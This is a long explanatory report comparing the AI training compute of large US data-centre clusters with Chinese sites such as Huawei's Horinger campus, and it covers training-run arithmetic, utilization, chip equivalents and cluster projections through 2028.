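# Can China sustain frontier AI training runs as US clusters grow to 300,000 to 500,000 GPUs?

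## What is a training cluster, and how is its size measured?

A training cluster is a large group of AI chips connected by a fast network so they can all work on one job. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that AI models need. The American company Nvidia sells the most of them (its chips are also called GPUs), and China's leading designer is Huawei, with its Ascend line. Developers use clusters to train large models like the ones behind ChatGPT, and the biggest clusters, all in the United States, now hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Since October 2022 the US government has limited which chips Chinese companies may buy, and it changed those rules sharply in November 2026. Frontier models are those among the most capable at their release. Whether Chinese developers can keep training them depends a good deal on how much computing power those developers can bring together and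 how much a single training run needs, both of which are easy to misjudge.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training starts with parameters that predict nothing useful and improves them in small steps. At each step, the chips compute the model's predictions for a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). They then compare the predictions with the real text and calculate which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. The full set of corrections is called the gradient. The cluster applies it, and the next step starts from the new parameters.

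Each chip processes its own share of the batch, so each computes a different gradient. The chips have to combine these gradients before going on, or they would soon be training thousands of slightly different models. They also have to communicate because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Beam, a model that the American company Reflection AI announced in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about a terabyte, while the chips Reflection used have less than 0.3 terabytes of memory each. One copy of the model is therefore split across many chips, which exchange intermediate results during every step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the chips gather parameters from one another on the way forward through the model and combine gradients on the way back, and how Reflection's engineers try to make this communication happen while the chips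 are computing. Some of it still can't be overlapped with computing. Each step also lasts until the slowest chip finishes, so one broken chip can hold up thousands.

All this describes pre-training, the first stage and traditionally the one that uses the most computing. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its successes and failures determine how it is updated. This work is less tightly coordinated across chips, since for every chip that updated Beam, between four and five others were generating attempts. It is also no longer a small part of training. Beam's pre-training used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, while its main reinforcement learning campaign used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, or more than twice as many chip-days.

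### Whose chips, and how many in one run?

Press reports often confuse four different counts: the chips in a country, the chips a company has, the chips at one site, and the chips that work on one training run. These counts can differ widely, as they do for Huawei's Ascend 910C chip. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that total sales of the 910C had reached 907,000 by the end of March 2026. From satellite images, they estimate that about 105,000 of these, roughly a ninth, were running at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. The images don't show how many of those 105,000 chips have ever worked on the same training run.

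Company totals depend on whether they count computing power used or owned, because developers rent much of what they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the two. The computing power a developer uses covers research experiments and inference (running finished models for customers) as well as training, so it doesn't show the size of a single run. National totals can overstate the computing power in use, because a chip that a manufacturer has sold may not yet be running. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (2025), You, Somala and Edelman point this out for AMD, a smaller American chip designer. Cottier and Bye allow four months between sale and use for Huawei.

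### How much computation, and how long?

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation on numbers with a decimal point is a FLOP, and for language models there is a simple estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is 2 × 3, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Each parameter takes part in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to get the gradient takes about twice as much computation as going forwards, so the total is three times that of the forward pass. The word "active" matters because many current models, including Beam, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, counts only that part. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters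 per token and saw 23.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If every token had passed through every parameter, the total would have been 21 times as high.

This rule of thumb ignores most of the computation used for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text. For the Swiss model Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, while the developers' own count in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10^24. That 7% error is too small to matter here. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is a more serious omission because that stage took so many chip-days for Beam.

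The time a run takes follows from its size and the cluster:

run time = training computation ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × utilization × productive time)

Rated speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can do per second, and it can overstate the speed available for training. NVIDIA lists its GB300 rack, which holds 72 chips, at 360 × 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit number format, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. That figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. Large training runs mostly use ordinary "dense" arithmetic, which skips none, and for that the rated speed is half as high, about 2.5 × 10^15 per chip.

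Utilization is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into the model's own calculations. The rest is lost while chips wait for memory or for each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, trained on Nvidia's older H100 chips. Beam's utilization was well below both ranges, at 21% when running steadily and 18% including the slow warm-up after each restart.

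Adding chips tends to lower utilization, but how much depends on whether there is enough work for all of them. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports tests in which spreading the same batch over 12,288 chips instead of 6,144 reduced each chip's useful speed by about 8%. When the batch grew along with the cluster, going from 4,096 chips to 12,288 reduced it by less than 2%.

Productive time is the share of elapsed time in which the run moves forward. Failures, restarts and the loss of work done since the last saved copy reduce it. Beam's pre-training was productive for 77% of the elapsed time, with 103 recoveries. The other 23% includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. After the engineers fixed a batch of problems, productive time was 92% over the last fifth of the steps.

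At full rated speed, Beam's 6,144 chips would have finished pre-training in under three days. With 18% utilization and 77% productive time, the formula gives about 20 days, and the run took 21.9. This agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because Reflection calculates utilization with the same factor of 6. Only about an eighth of the cluster's rated capacity went into training the model.

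The largest American sites are reaching 400,000 GB300-class chips. If each chip performs 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and utilization is 35%, a cluster of that size does roughly 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, assuming no lost time. That is about 800 times the compute used for Beam's pre-training. The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

| Utilization | Productive time | Computation by 400,000 chips in 90 days |
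|---|---|---|
| 35% | 100% | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 35% | 92% | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 35% | 77% | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 18% | 77% | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

A well-run cluster can do as much work as a badly run one more than twice its size. This matters for China because chips are the scarce input there.

By the same formula, a developer with fewer chips can do the same amount of computation by running for longer. With a fifth of the chips, the 90-day run takes 450 days, but rivals keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that competition between products favours shorter runs. It suggests that runs of more than a year make most sense for a developer who expects chips and methods to improve more slowly than they have so far. Otherwise, a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can still finish first.

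### Why a bare chip count misleads

An Nvidia B300 is rated more than three times as fast as an Ascend 910C, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that first shipped in 2022) with the same total rated speed. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense speed in an 8-bit format by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 910C doesn't support that format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. Cottier and Bye rate a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100 and a B200 or B300 at about 2.5. A site with 100,000 910Cs has about 76,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as a site with 30,000 B300s. Some figures are given in B300-equivalents, which use the B300 as the unit and make a 910C worth about 0.3.

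The ratings themselves are slightly imprecise. You et al. found published 16-bit figures for the 910C of 780 to 800 trillion operations per second, which would make it about 0.8 of an H100. Figures for its predecessor, the 910B, range from 280 to 400. Chips in Nvidia's rack systems are rated about 10% higher than the same chips sold separately, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. These differences don't change the broad picture, but they are one reason two careful estimates of the same building can differ.

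A bigger problem is that the measure covers only arithmetic, and in only one number format at a time. Formats with fewer bits are faster but less precise. In 4-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is rated 7.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's newest design, based on SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* for the GB300 and Epoch AI's figure for the Ascend. In 8-bit arithmetic, it is about 5 times as fast. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch the numbers it works on, is only twice as high. Which of these gaps matters depends on the job. Reflection trained Beam mostly in a 16-bit format, where 4-bit speed doesn't help. Reinforcement learning involves generating a great deal of text, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

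H100-equivalents also leave out the network. Each chip in a GB300 rack can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the rack, but only 100 to chips outside it. The group of chips on the fastest links is called the scale-up domain, and engineers try to keep the parts of a job that exchange the most data inside it. Huawei builds larger domains out of weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them, at 400 gigabytes per second each. A count in H100-equivalents ignores both the larger domain and the slower links. Yet *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that scattering a job at random over a cluster of just 512 chips can make it two to three times slower on the same hardware.

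Software also affects how fast a cluster trains. Reflection's engineers found that one small routine was taking up parts of each chip that the network traffic also needed, and replacing it with another version made every training step 10% shorter. Nvidia's customers have had many years to find such problems. Huawei's software is newer, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100-equivalent rating implies.

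### What would it mean to "sustain" frontier training?

The most demanding reading of the question is that China must match the largest American run at any given time. The 400,000-chip cluster above amounts to a million H100-equivalents. Matching it would take about 1.3 million 910Cs working on one job, which is more than Huawei had sold in total by the end of March 2026.

A looser reading is that Chinese models stay among the leaders at a roughly steady lag. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 12, 2026), Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, even though the United States has about seven times as much computing power. This reading compares models by capability and release date. Chinese runs could fall further behind in FLOP while the lag in months stayed the same, if Chinese developers got more out of each operation or learned quickly from what others had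 done.

"Sustain" could also mean completing runs of some fixed size. A common marker is 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025. About 49,000 910Cs could do that much computation in 90 days, assuming no lost time and a generous 35% utilization. That is less than half of what Cottier and Bye think is running at Horinger. But a fixed threshold gets easier to reach every year and falls further behind the frontier. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI expects around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

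## How large are US clusters, and how much of one does a single run use?

The first cluster of 100,000 AI chips, Colossus 1, started up in Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had begun converting a former Electrolux building for it that April. By February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), the site held 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), and in July xAI added 30,000 of the newer B200s. The cluster has barely changed since. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in May 2026 to rent all of it. Its computing power is equivalent to 276,000 H100s, now less than a fifth of the largest site's.

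Several sites have held that record. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, took it in June 2025 with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta passed it in October with 388,000, but New Carlisle led again by December and reached 686,000 in March 2026. Colossus 2, a second Memphis site, passed a million in June. Epoch AI calculated that month that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the pace has held. By late November Colossus 2 had reached 1.475 million, about 15 times the size of the first Colossus 27 months earlier. It has roughly six times as many chips, and each is about 2.5 times as fast.

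### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI's directory of data centres separates operating capacity from planned capacity, which news reports often present as if it were already running. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company filings to judge when each building starts work. It puts five American sites above 750,000 H100-equivalents, and the table adds four smaller ones that serve the same group of developers. IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone, and cooling and other overheads add 20–50%.

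| Site | Users | Chips | H100-equivalents | B300-equivalents | IT power | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,475,000 | 580,000 | 1,246 MW | Nov 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,019,000 | 400,000 | 824 MW | Nov 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 | 320,000 | 1,037 MW | Nov 2026 |
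| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Nvidia B300 | 770,000 | 300,000 | 676 MW | Nov 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | Nvidia B200 | 769,000 | 300,000 | 636 MW | Nov 2026 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google DeepMind (speculative) | Google TPU v5p, v5e | 637,000 | 250,000 | 368 MW | Sep 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | Nvidia B200 | 446,000 | 180,000 | 369 MW | Jul 2026 |
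| New Albany, Ohio | Google DeepMind (speculative) | Google TPU v5e, v5p, v6e | 324,000 | 130,000 | 333 MW | Sep 2026 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Anthropic | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 276,000 | 110,000 | 340 MW | Jun 2026 |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Cursor makes a coding tool, and Stargate is OpenAI's data centre programme. B300-equivalents are H100-equivalents divided by 2.53. For sites with only B200s and B300s, the B300-equivalent column is also roughly the number of chips.

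By this measure, four sites fall between 300,000 and 500,000. Abilene is well inside the range, while New Carlisle, Prometheus and Atlanta are just above its lower end. Colossus 2 is above the range, and the other four sites are below it.

The sites rank differently by actual chip count. Amazon's cloud chief said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Seven buildings were in service there at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), and 18 are now. The site therefore probably holds more than a million chips, yet it has less computing power than Abilene with its 400,000. Google's TPUs are also slower than an H100, so Pryor must hold more than 637,000 of them.

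The evidence is strongest for Colossus 2, because SpaceX described it in the filing for its stock market listing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes its chip counts mainly from that filing, which lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips, a second of 110,000 GB300s and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Based on the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines, Epoch AI thinks the expansion was running by mid-June 2026, bringing the total to at least 440,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated the site's computing power at 1.112 million H100-equivalents in August and has since raised the estimate to 1.475 million. Cottier and Bye seem to have used the August figure when they wrote in November that Colossus 2 had about 14 times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. With the newer figure, the ratio is about 18.

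Abilene has eight similar buildings, and Epoch AI thinks the first holds 50,000 GB200s. Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight. At 50,000 each, those six hold about 300,000 chips. In *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), Epoch AI infers the other 100,000 by assuming that the last two buildings took as long to finish as an earlier one and so began operating around the beginning of November.

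The figure for Prometheus is less certain. Meta built the site from ordinary data centres, rented space and weatherproof tents spread along a business park. On August 31, an infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roofs of four tents in a group of six, and a nearby gas plant running at about two-thirds of its capacity. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) estimated 536,000 H100-equivalents, or about 210,000 chips. The 770,000 in the table assumes that two gas plants were running fully by the end of November and that eight more tents were in service as a result.

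The chip count in Rojas's *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (2026) is far less exact than it looks. It matches the 769,000 H100-equivalents in *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), which Epoch AI estimated partly from the cooling equipment visible from above. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If the chip count has the same margin, Atlanta could hold between 220,000 and 430,000 chips.

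Google has no site in the top five, but it spreads its chips widely. Epoch AI's June data included 17 Google sites, some still under construction. Google's largest site is therefore a poor guide to its total computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026) and *Google New Albany* (2026) both describe the sites' links to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as speculative.

### How many of the chips work on one run?

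The leading American developers rarely publish how many chips or how much FLOP a training run used, so outsiders have to estimate both from the hardware. In one of the few public figures, xAI reported in February 2025 that it was "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs" at Colossus 1. This is ambiguous because several jobs could have shared the chips. If a single job did use 150,000 H100s, it would have performed about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilization.

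Knowing the FLOP total wouldn't settle the chip count either. All 100,000 of the original Colossus chips would have needed about 33 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the mark Grok-3 passed that month, and half of them would have needed about 67 days. The cluster had been running for more than five months by then, so there was time for either.

Most runs probably use much less than a whole site, partly because of timing. A model that comes out in December 2026 probably began pre-training months earlier, on the chips then in service. In June, Abilene had four buildings in service with about 200,000 chips, half of today's number. Because sites are doubling every seven months, a new model will usually have trained on a much smaller cluster than the one being reported when it comes out.

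A single site can also contain more than one cluster. SpaceX's filing describes the first 220,000 chips at Colossus 2 as two clusters, one for each generation of chip. Three companies now use the site. Epoch AI's directory groups nearby buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, whether or not a network connects them. Epoch AI also warns that owners can divide a data centre between users or run many jobs there at once.

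Developers also need chips to test new methods in smaller runs, many of which yield nothing useful. Reinforcement learning takes a growing share, and customers use the finished models all day. OpenAI, for example, has to run ChatGPT on the same fleet it uses for research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that fleet at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents across all sites, based on the power capacity OpenAI has disclosed.

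The final run may account for a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model. Pre-training took less than a third of the chip-days that Reflection AI used for Beam's two main stages, not counting experiments.

A run that uses a fifth of a site's annual computation could still use all of its chips. A developer could give the run the entire site for 73 days and use the site for other work for the rest of the year. On 400,000 GB300-class chips at 35% utilization, with no lost time, that run would reach about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the developer set aside 80,000 of the chips for 90 days, the run would reach about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about a quarter as much. Both scenarios are consistent with what is publicly known about the largest sites.

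To match the smaller run in the same 90 days at equal utilization, a Chinese developer would need about 265,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, two and a half times the number that Cottier and Bye think are running at Horinger. Matching the larger run would take more than a million. The developer would also need chips for its own experiments and customers.

A run can also be larger than a site. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a dedicated network connects its Fairwater data centres so that they can train models together. The two now running have about 480,000 chips between them, near the top of the 300,000 to 500,000 range, but the announcement doesn't give the size of any run that has used the network. Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, also crosses state lines. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s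 Claude* that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips spread over three states. "Running" may well include answering customers, which needs no coordination between distant sites.

The largest American sites have roughly 300,000 to 500,000 chips. A single training run could use that many, but the largest run supported by public evidence used about 150,000, in early 2025.

### What is due in 2027 and 2028?

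Epoch AI projects that several sites now under construction will be at least three times the size of Colossus 2 when complete, though Colossus 2 may grow further.

| Site | Main user | Projected H100-equivalents | Projected IT power | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.8 million | 1,531 MW | Early 2027 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1.7 million | 1,925 MW | Early 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | 4.5 million | 2,263 MW | Mid-2028 |
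| Prometheus | Meta | 1.2 million | 1,022 MW | Mid-2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 5.1 million | 1,750 MW | Late 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 5.2 million | 2,064 MW | Late 2029 |

Much of the growth will come from better chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects that the site's electrical power will rise about sixfold between now and May 2028, while its computing power will rise tenfold.

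If the size of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 4.8 million H100-equivalents in November 2027 and 16 million a year later. The largest project in the table due by the end of 2028, Stargate New Mexico, would have only 5.1 million, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026). Growing from Colossus 2's current size to that in two years would mean doubling about every 13 months.

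The slowdown may not be real, because the directory includes a planned site only once construction has started, and some builders now finish very quickly. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, say one new building at Colossus 2 took about five months and expect another to take four. ServerNews reported in *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) that Musk wants two more sites for the project, just across the state line in Mississippi, ready by the end of 2026. SpaceX has raised its target for 2027 to about 13 gigawatts across many sites, more than ten times what Colossus 2 uses now. Knuhtsen and colleagues think SpaceX can meet that target, but they found 3.6 gigawatts under construction in early November.

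Plans like these have a mixed record. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents during 2026, and it did. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach a million by October 1, but found just over half that. It also expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have about 990,000 by mid-November. That would have ranked third in late November, but the site isn't in the top five. During November, Hyperion's expected completion moved from 2028 to late 2029, though its planned size also grew. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) lists about a quarter more power than the version from three weeks earlier. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took on a 900-megawatt project next door. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, from April 2026, reports that OpenAI chose to put that capacity elsewhere, so this cancellation didn't reduce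 overall computing power.

It is harder to say how fast the runs themselves are growing. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected from the existing trend that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If xAI's 150,000 chips in February 2025 were all working on one run, reaching 2.5 million by November 2027 would mean growth of a little under threefold a year, somewhat slower than the largest sites have grown so far. A run of that size would need about a million B300s, more than Colossus 2 is due to have in early 2027, or 3.3 million Ascend 910Cs, over three times as many as Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

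## How large are the biggest clusters inside China?

The largest site in China that outsiders have measured has the computing power of about 123,000 H100s, a twelfth of what Colossus 2 has. Even that figure is based on satellite images, because Chinese operators publish much less than American ones. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the biggest tenant of Chinese data centres, is private and files no public accounts, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, another SemiAnalysis study (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

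The quality of the evidence therefore matters as much as the numbers. In the table, "observed" means analysts have studied the buildings in satellite images. "Disclosed" means the operator says the cluster is running. "Reported" means journalists have described it based on unnamed people or planning documents. "Announced" means a company has described a product or plan.

| Site or system | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status | Evidence |
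|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | Ascend 910C (inferred) | 123,000 | Running | Observed |
| Huawei Wuhu | Huawei Ascend (likely) | Similar to Horinger or slightly more | Running (likely) | Observed |
| Huawei Horinger | 105,000 Ascend 910C, 8,000 Ascend 910B (inferred) | 81,000 | Running | Observed |
| Shenzhen | About 14,000 Ascend 910C | 11,000–14,000 | Running | Disclosed |
| Z.ai, location undisclosed | Chinese, number unknown | Unknown | Partly running | Reported |
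| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | 160,000 Ascend 950DT | 81,000 | Planned | Reported |
| 39 sites, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai | 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 | 115,000 | Planned in 2025 | Reported |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 524,288 Ascend 950DT | 265,000 | No known installation | Announced |

### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area, near Inner Mongolia's capital, Hohhot, is the best studied of these sites. Land clearing began in October 2023 in three zones, West, South and North. Cottier and Bye examined the cooling equipment in all three using high-resolution satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits how much computing equipment it can run. They used the number, type and size of the cooling towers and chillers to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and from that its IT power.

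The three zones have nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers. AI servers tend to have more than ten times the power density of average data centre equipment, so they need more cooling, and Cottier and Bye therefore ruled out the North zone. That left two apparently complete buildings in the West zone and two in the South, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

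Three of the four buildings seem to be running, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the spinning blades of the cooling fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. A local government announcement in September mentioned a completion filing for the fourth building. *Huawei Horinger* allows three more months for installing servers, which puts the opening in late December.

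To account for unused racks, Epoch AI multiplies the buildings' capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. This lowers the total for all four buildings from 286 MW to about 216 MW. The three now running account for 170 MW of that.

The images can't show which chips are in the racks, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds whatever Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. On that basis, the first building, which was running by June 2025, has mostly 910Cs and some older 910Bs, and the others have only 910Cs. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips in operation, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The images date from August 2026 or earlier and the sales estimates run to March, so both predate the November changes in US rules.

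The estimate could be wrong at several points. Operators often install spare cooling, which can far exceed a building's present load, and a turning fan shows only that the building is giving off some heat, not how much. The 76% figure describes a whole district, and Huawei's AI buildings may be fuller or emptier than their neighbours. If every rack were in use, the estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000. Cottier and Bye also think the campus serves a variety of customers and uses, and any power that goes to ordinary cloud servers isn't running Ascends. They point out that Horinger would account for only 11% of the 910Cs sold, which makes their figure plausible but doesn't confirm it, and Huawei's sales total is also an outside estimate.

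None of this changes the comparison with the United States much. Horinger would have less than a tenth of the 1.475 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2 at the top of the range, and about 2% at the bottom.

Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. That is about the pace of the American record, which has doubled every seven months. But growth looks likely to slow. The fourth building would bring the site to 104,000 at the end of 2026, and only one more was under construction in August. Epoch AI expects that one to open around February 2028, which would bring the total to 141,000. It bases the date on how long Huawei spent on earlier buildings at Horinger and a similar one at Wuhu. One report mentions as many as 50 buildings in a second phase, which Epoch AI treats as unconfirmed.

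The new building can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 series chips. With 76% of the racks in use, that is 76,000 chips, but they add only 37,000 H100-equivalents because Epoch AI rates an Ascend 950DT at about half an H100. It rates the older 910C higher, at 0.76.

### Ulanqab and Wuhu

Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs for AI data centres and examined the top contenders in depth. They found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

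One of the biggest clusters is in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km from Beijing, and belongs to the data centre landlord VNET. On October 30, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimated its size at 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 MW. If all the chips are 910Cs, there are about 160,000 of them. The cluster has 50% more computing power than Horinger by this estimate, but the difference is well within the margin of error for Horinger.

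The evidence is also thinner. Epoch AI had four high-resolution images, the latest from May, and estimated that each building opened three months after its structure was completed. It inferred the type of chip partly from which chips were on the market. It lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips but marks both as speculative.

VNET has said the campus is oriented towards large language models and handles requests related to training. If the whole site worked on one training run for 90 days, at 35% utilization and with no lost time, it would perform about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and Horinger would perform about 2.2 × 10^26. Both are below the 4 × 10^26 that xAI's 150,000 H100s could have performed in early 2025, and 35% may be too high for Huawei's chips. It is also unknown whether either site's network can connect all its buildings for one job.

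Before the US rules changed in November, Epoch AI projected that the VNET campus would reach 388,000 H100-equivalents and 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027. The largest American site had 388,000 in October 2025, so VNET would reach that size about two years later. Filling the campus with 910Cs would take about 510,000 of them, more than half the number Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Construction may also slip. Contractors cleared the land for the western buildings in late 2024, but the buildings weren't structurally complete by mid-2026.

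The other candidate for China's largest cluster is Huawei's site in Wuhu, a city on the Yangtze in eastern China. Tom's Hardware describes a "data island" on former farmland, where Huawei and the three state telecom carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) are building next to each other at a reported cost of $37 billion. The stated goal is faster inference for people in nearby Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing, so much of Wuhu's computing power may go to answering users rather than training.

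### Clusters known from their operators or the press

The Shenzhen cluster is much smaller but better documented. DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* reports that it started up on March 26, 2026, with about 14,000 Ascend 910Cs and Chinese servers, networking, storage and software. "14,000P" means 14,000 petaflops, or 14 × 10^18 operations per second, but 14,000 910Cs are rated at only about 11,000 petaflops in total. That is the stated size of the cluster's second phase alone, so the chip count may leave out the first. By either figure, the cluster has about 1% of Colossus 2's computing power.

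The project reports 92% utilization, which seems to mean the share of the cluster that customers are using, not the share of rated speed that a training run achieves. Nearly 50 companies, universities and research institutes have signed up for the second phase, so most jobs on the cluster probably use a small part of it.

Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, has a site that could be much larger. TechNode (2026), relaying Bloomberg in July, reported that the company had finished building a 1-gigawatt-class data centre that uses only Chinese chips, and that part of it was running. Z.ai intends to use it to train and develop its frontier models, and also has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, notes that the location is undisclosed and that constructing a building this size takes less time than making enough chips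 to fill it.

Horinger's 170 MW supports about 113,000 chips. At that ratio, a gigawatt of IT power would support roughly 660,000, nearly three quarters of the number of 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March. Z.ai's site almost certainly doesn't have that many, and the reports don't include what share of the site is running.

A developer can also claim a large cluster without saying where it is. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether that claim is plausible.

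### DeepSeek's order and Huawei's SuperCluster

In early September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese model developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind, according to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), which covers the same report. But DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and has no plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026), which also relayed the report. The 160,000 chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, the same as Horinger has now.

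Delivery to DeepSeek could also take more than a year, according to 快科技, because shortages of high-end memory and other parts limit this year's output of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands, which Huawei has to divide among many customers. Later in September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips around the world. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed its plan, and that the site, in Ulanqab, would be roughly a gigawatt and is expected to be partly operating in late 2027 or early 2028.

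Huawei plans a cluster with more than three times as many chips as the VNET campus probably has. At its annual conference in September 2025, the company presented the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which would have 524,288 Ascend 950DTs and is due in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) describes 64 units called SuperPoDs, each with 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. Together they would cover about 64,000 square metres, not counting power and cooling equipment. The cluster's rated speed is 524 × 10^18 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 265,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Colossus 1 has.

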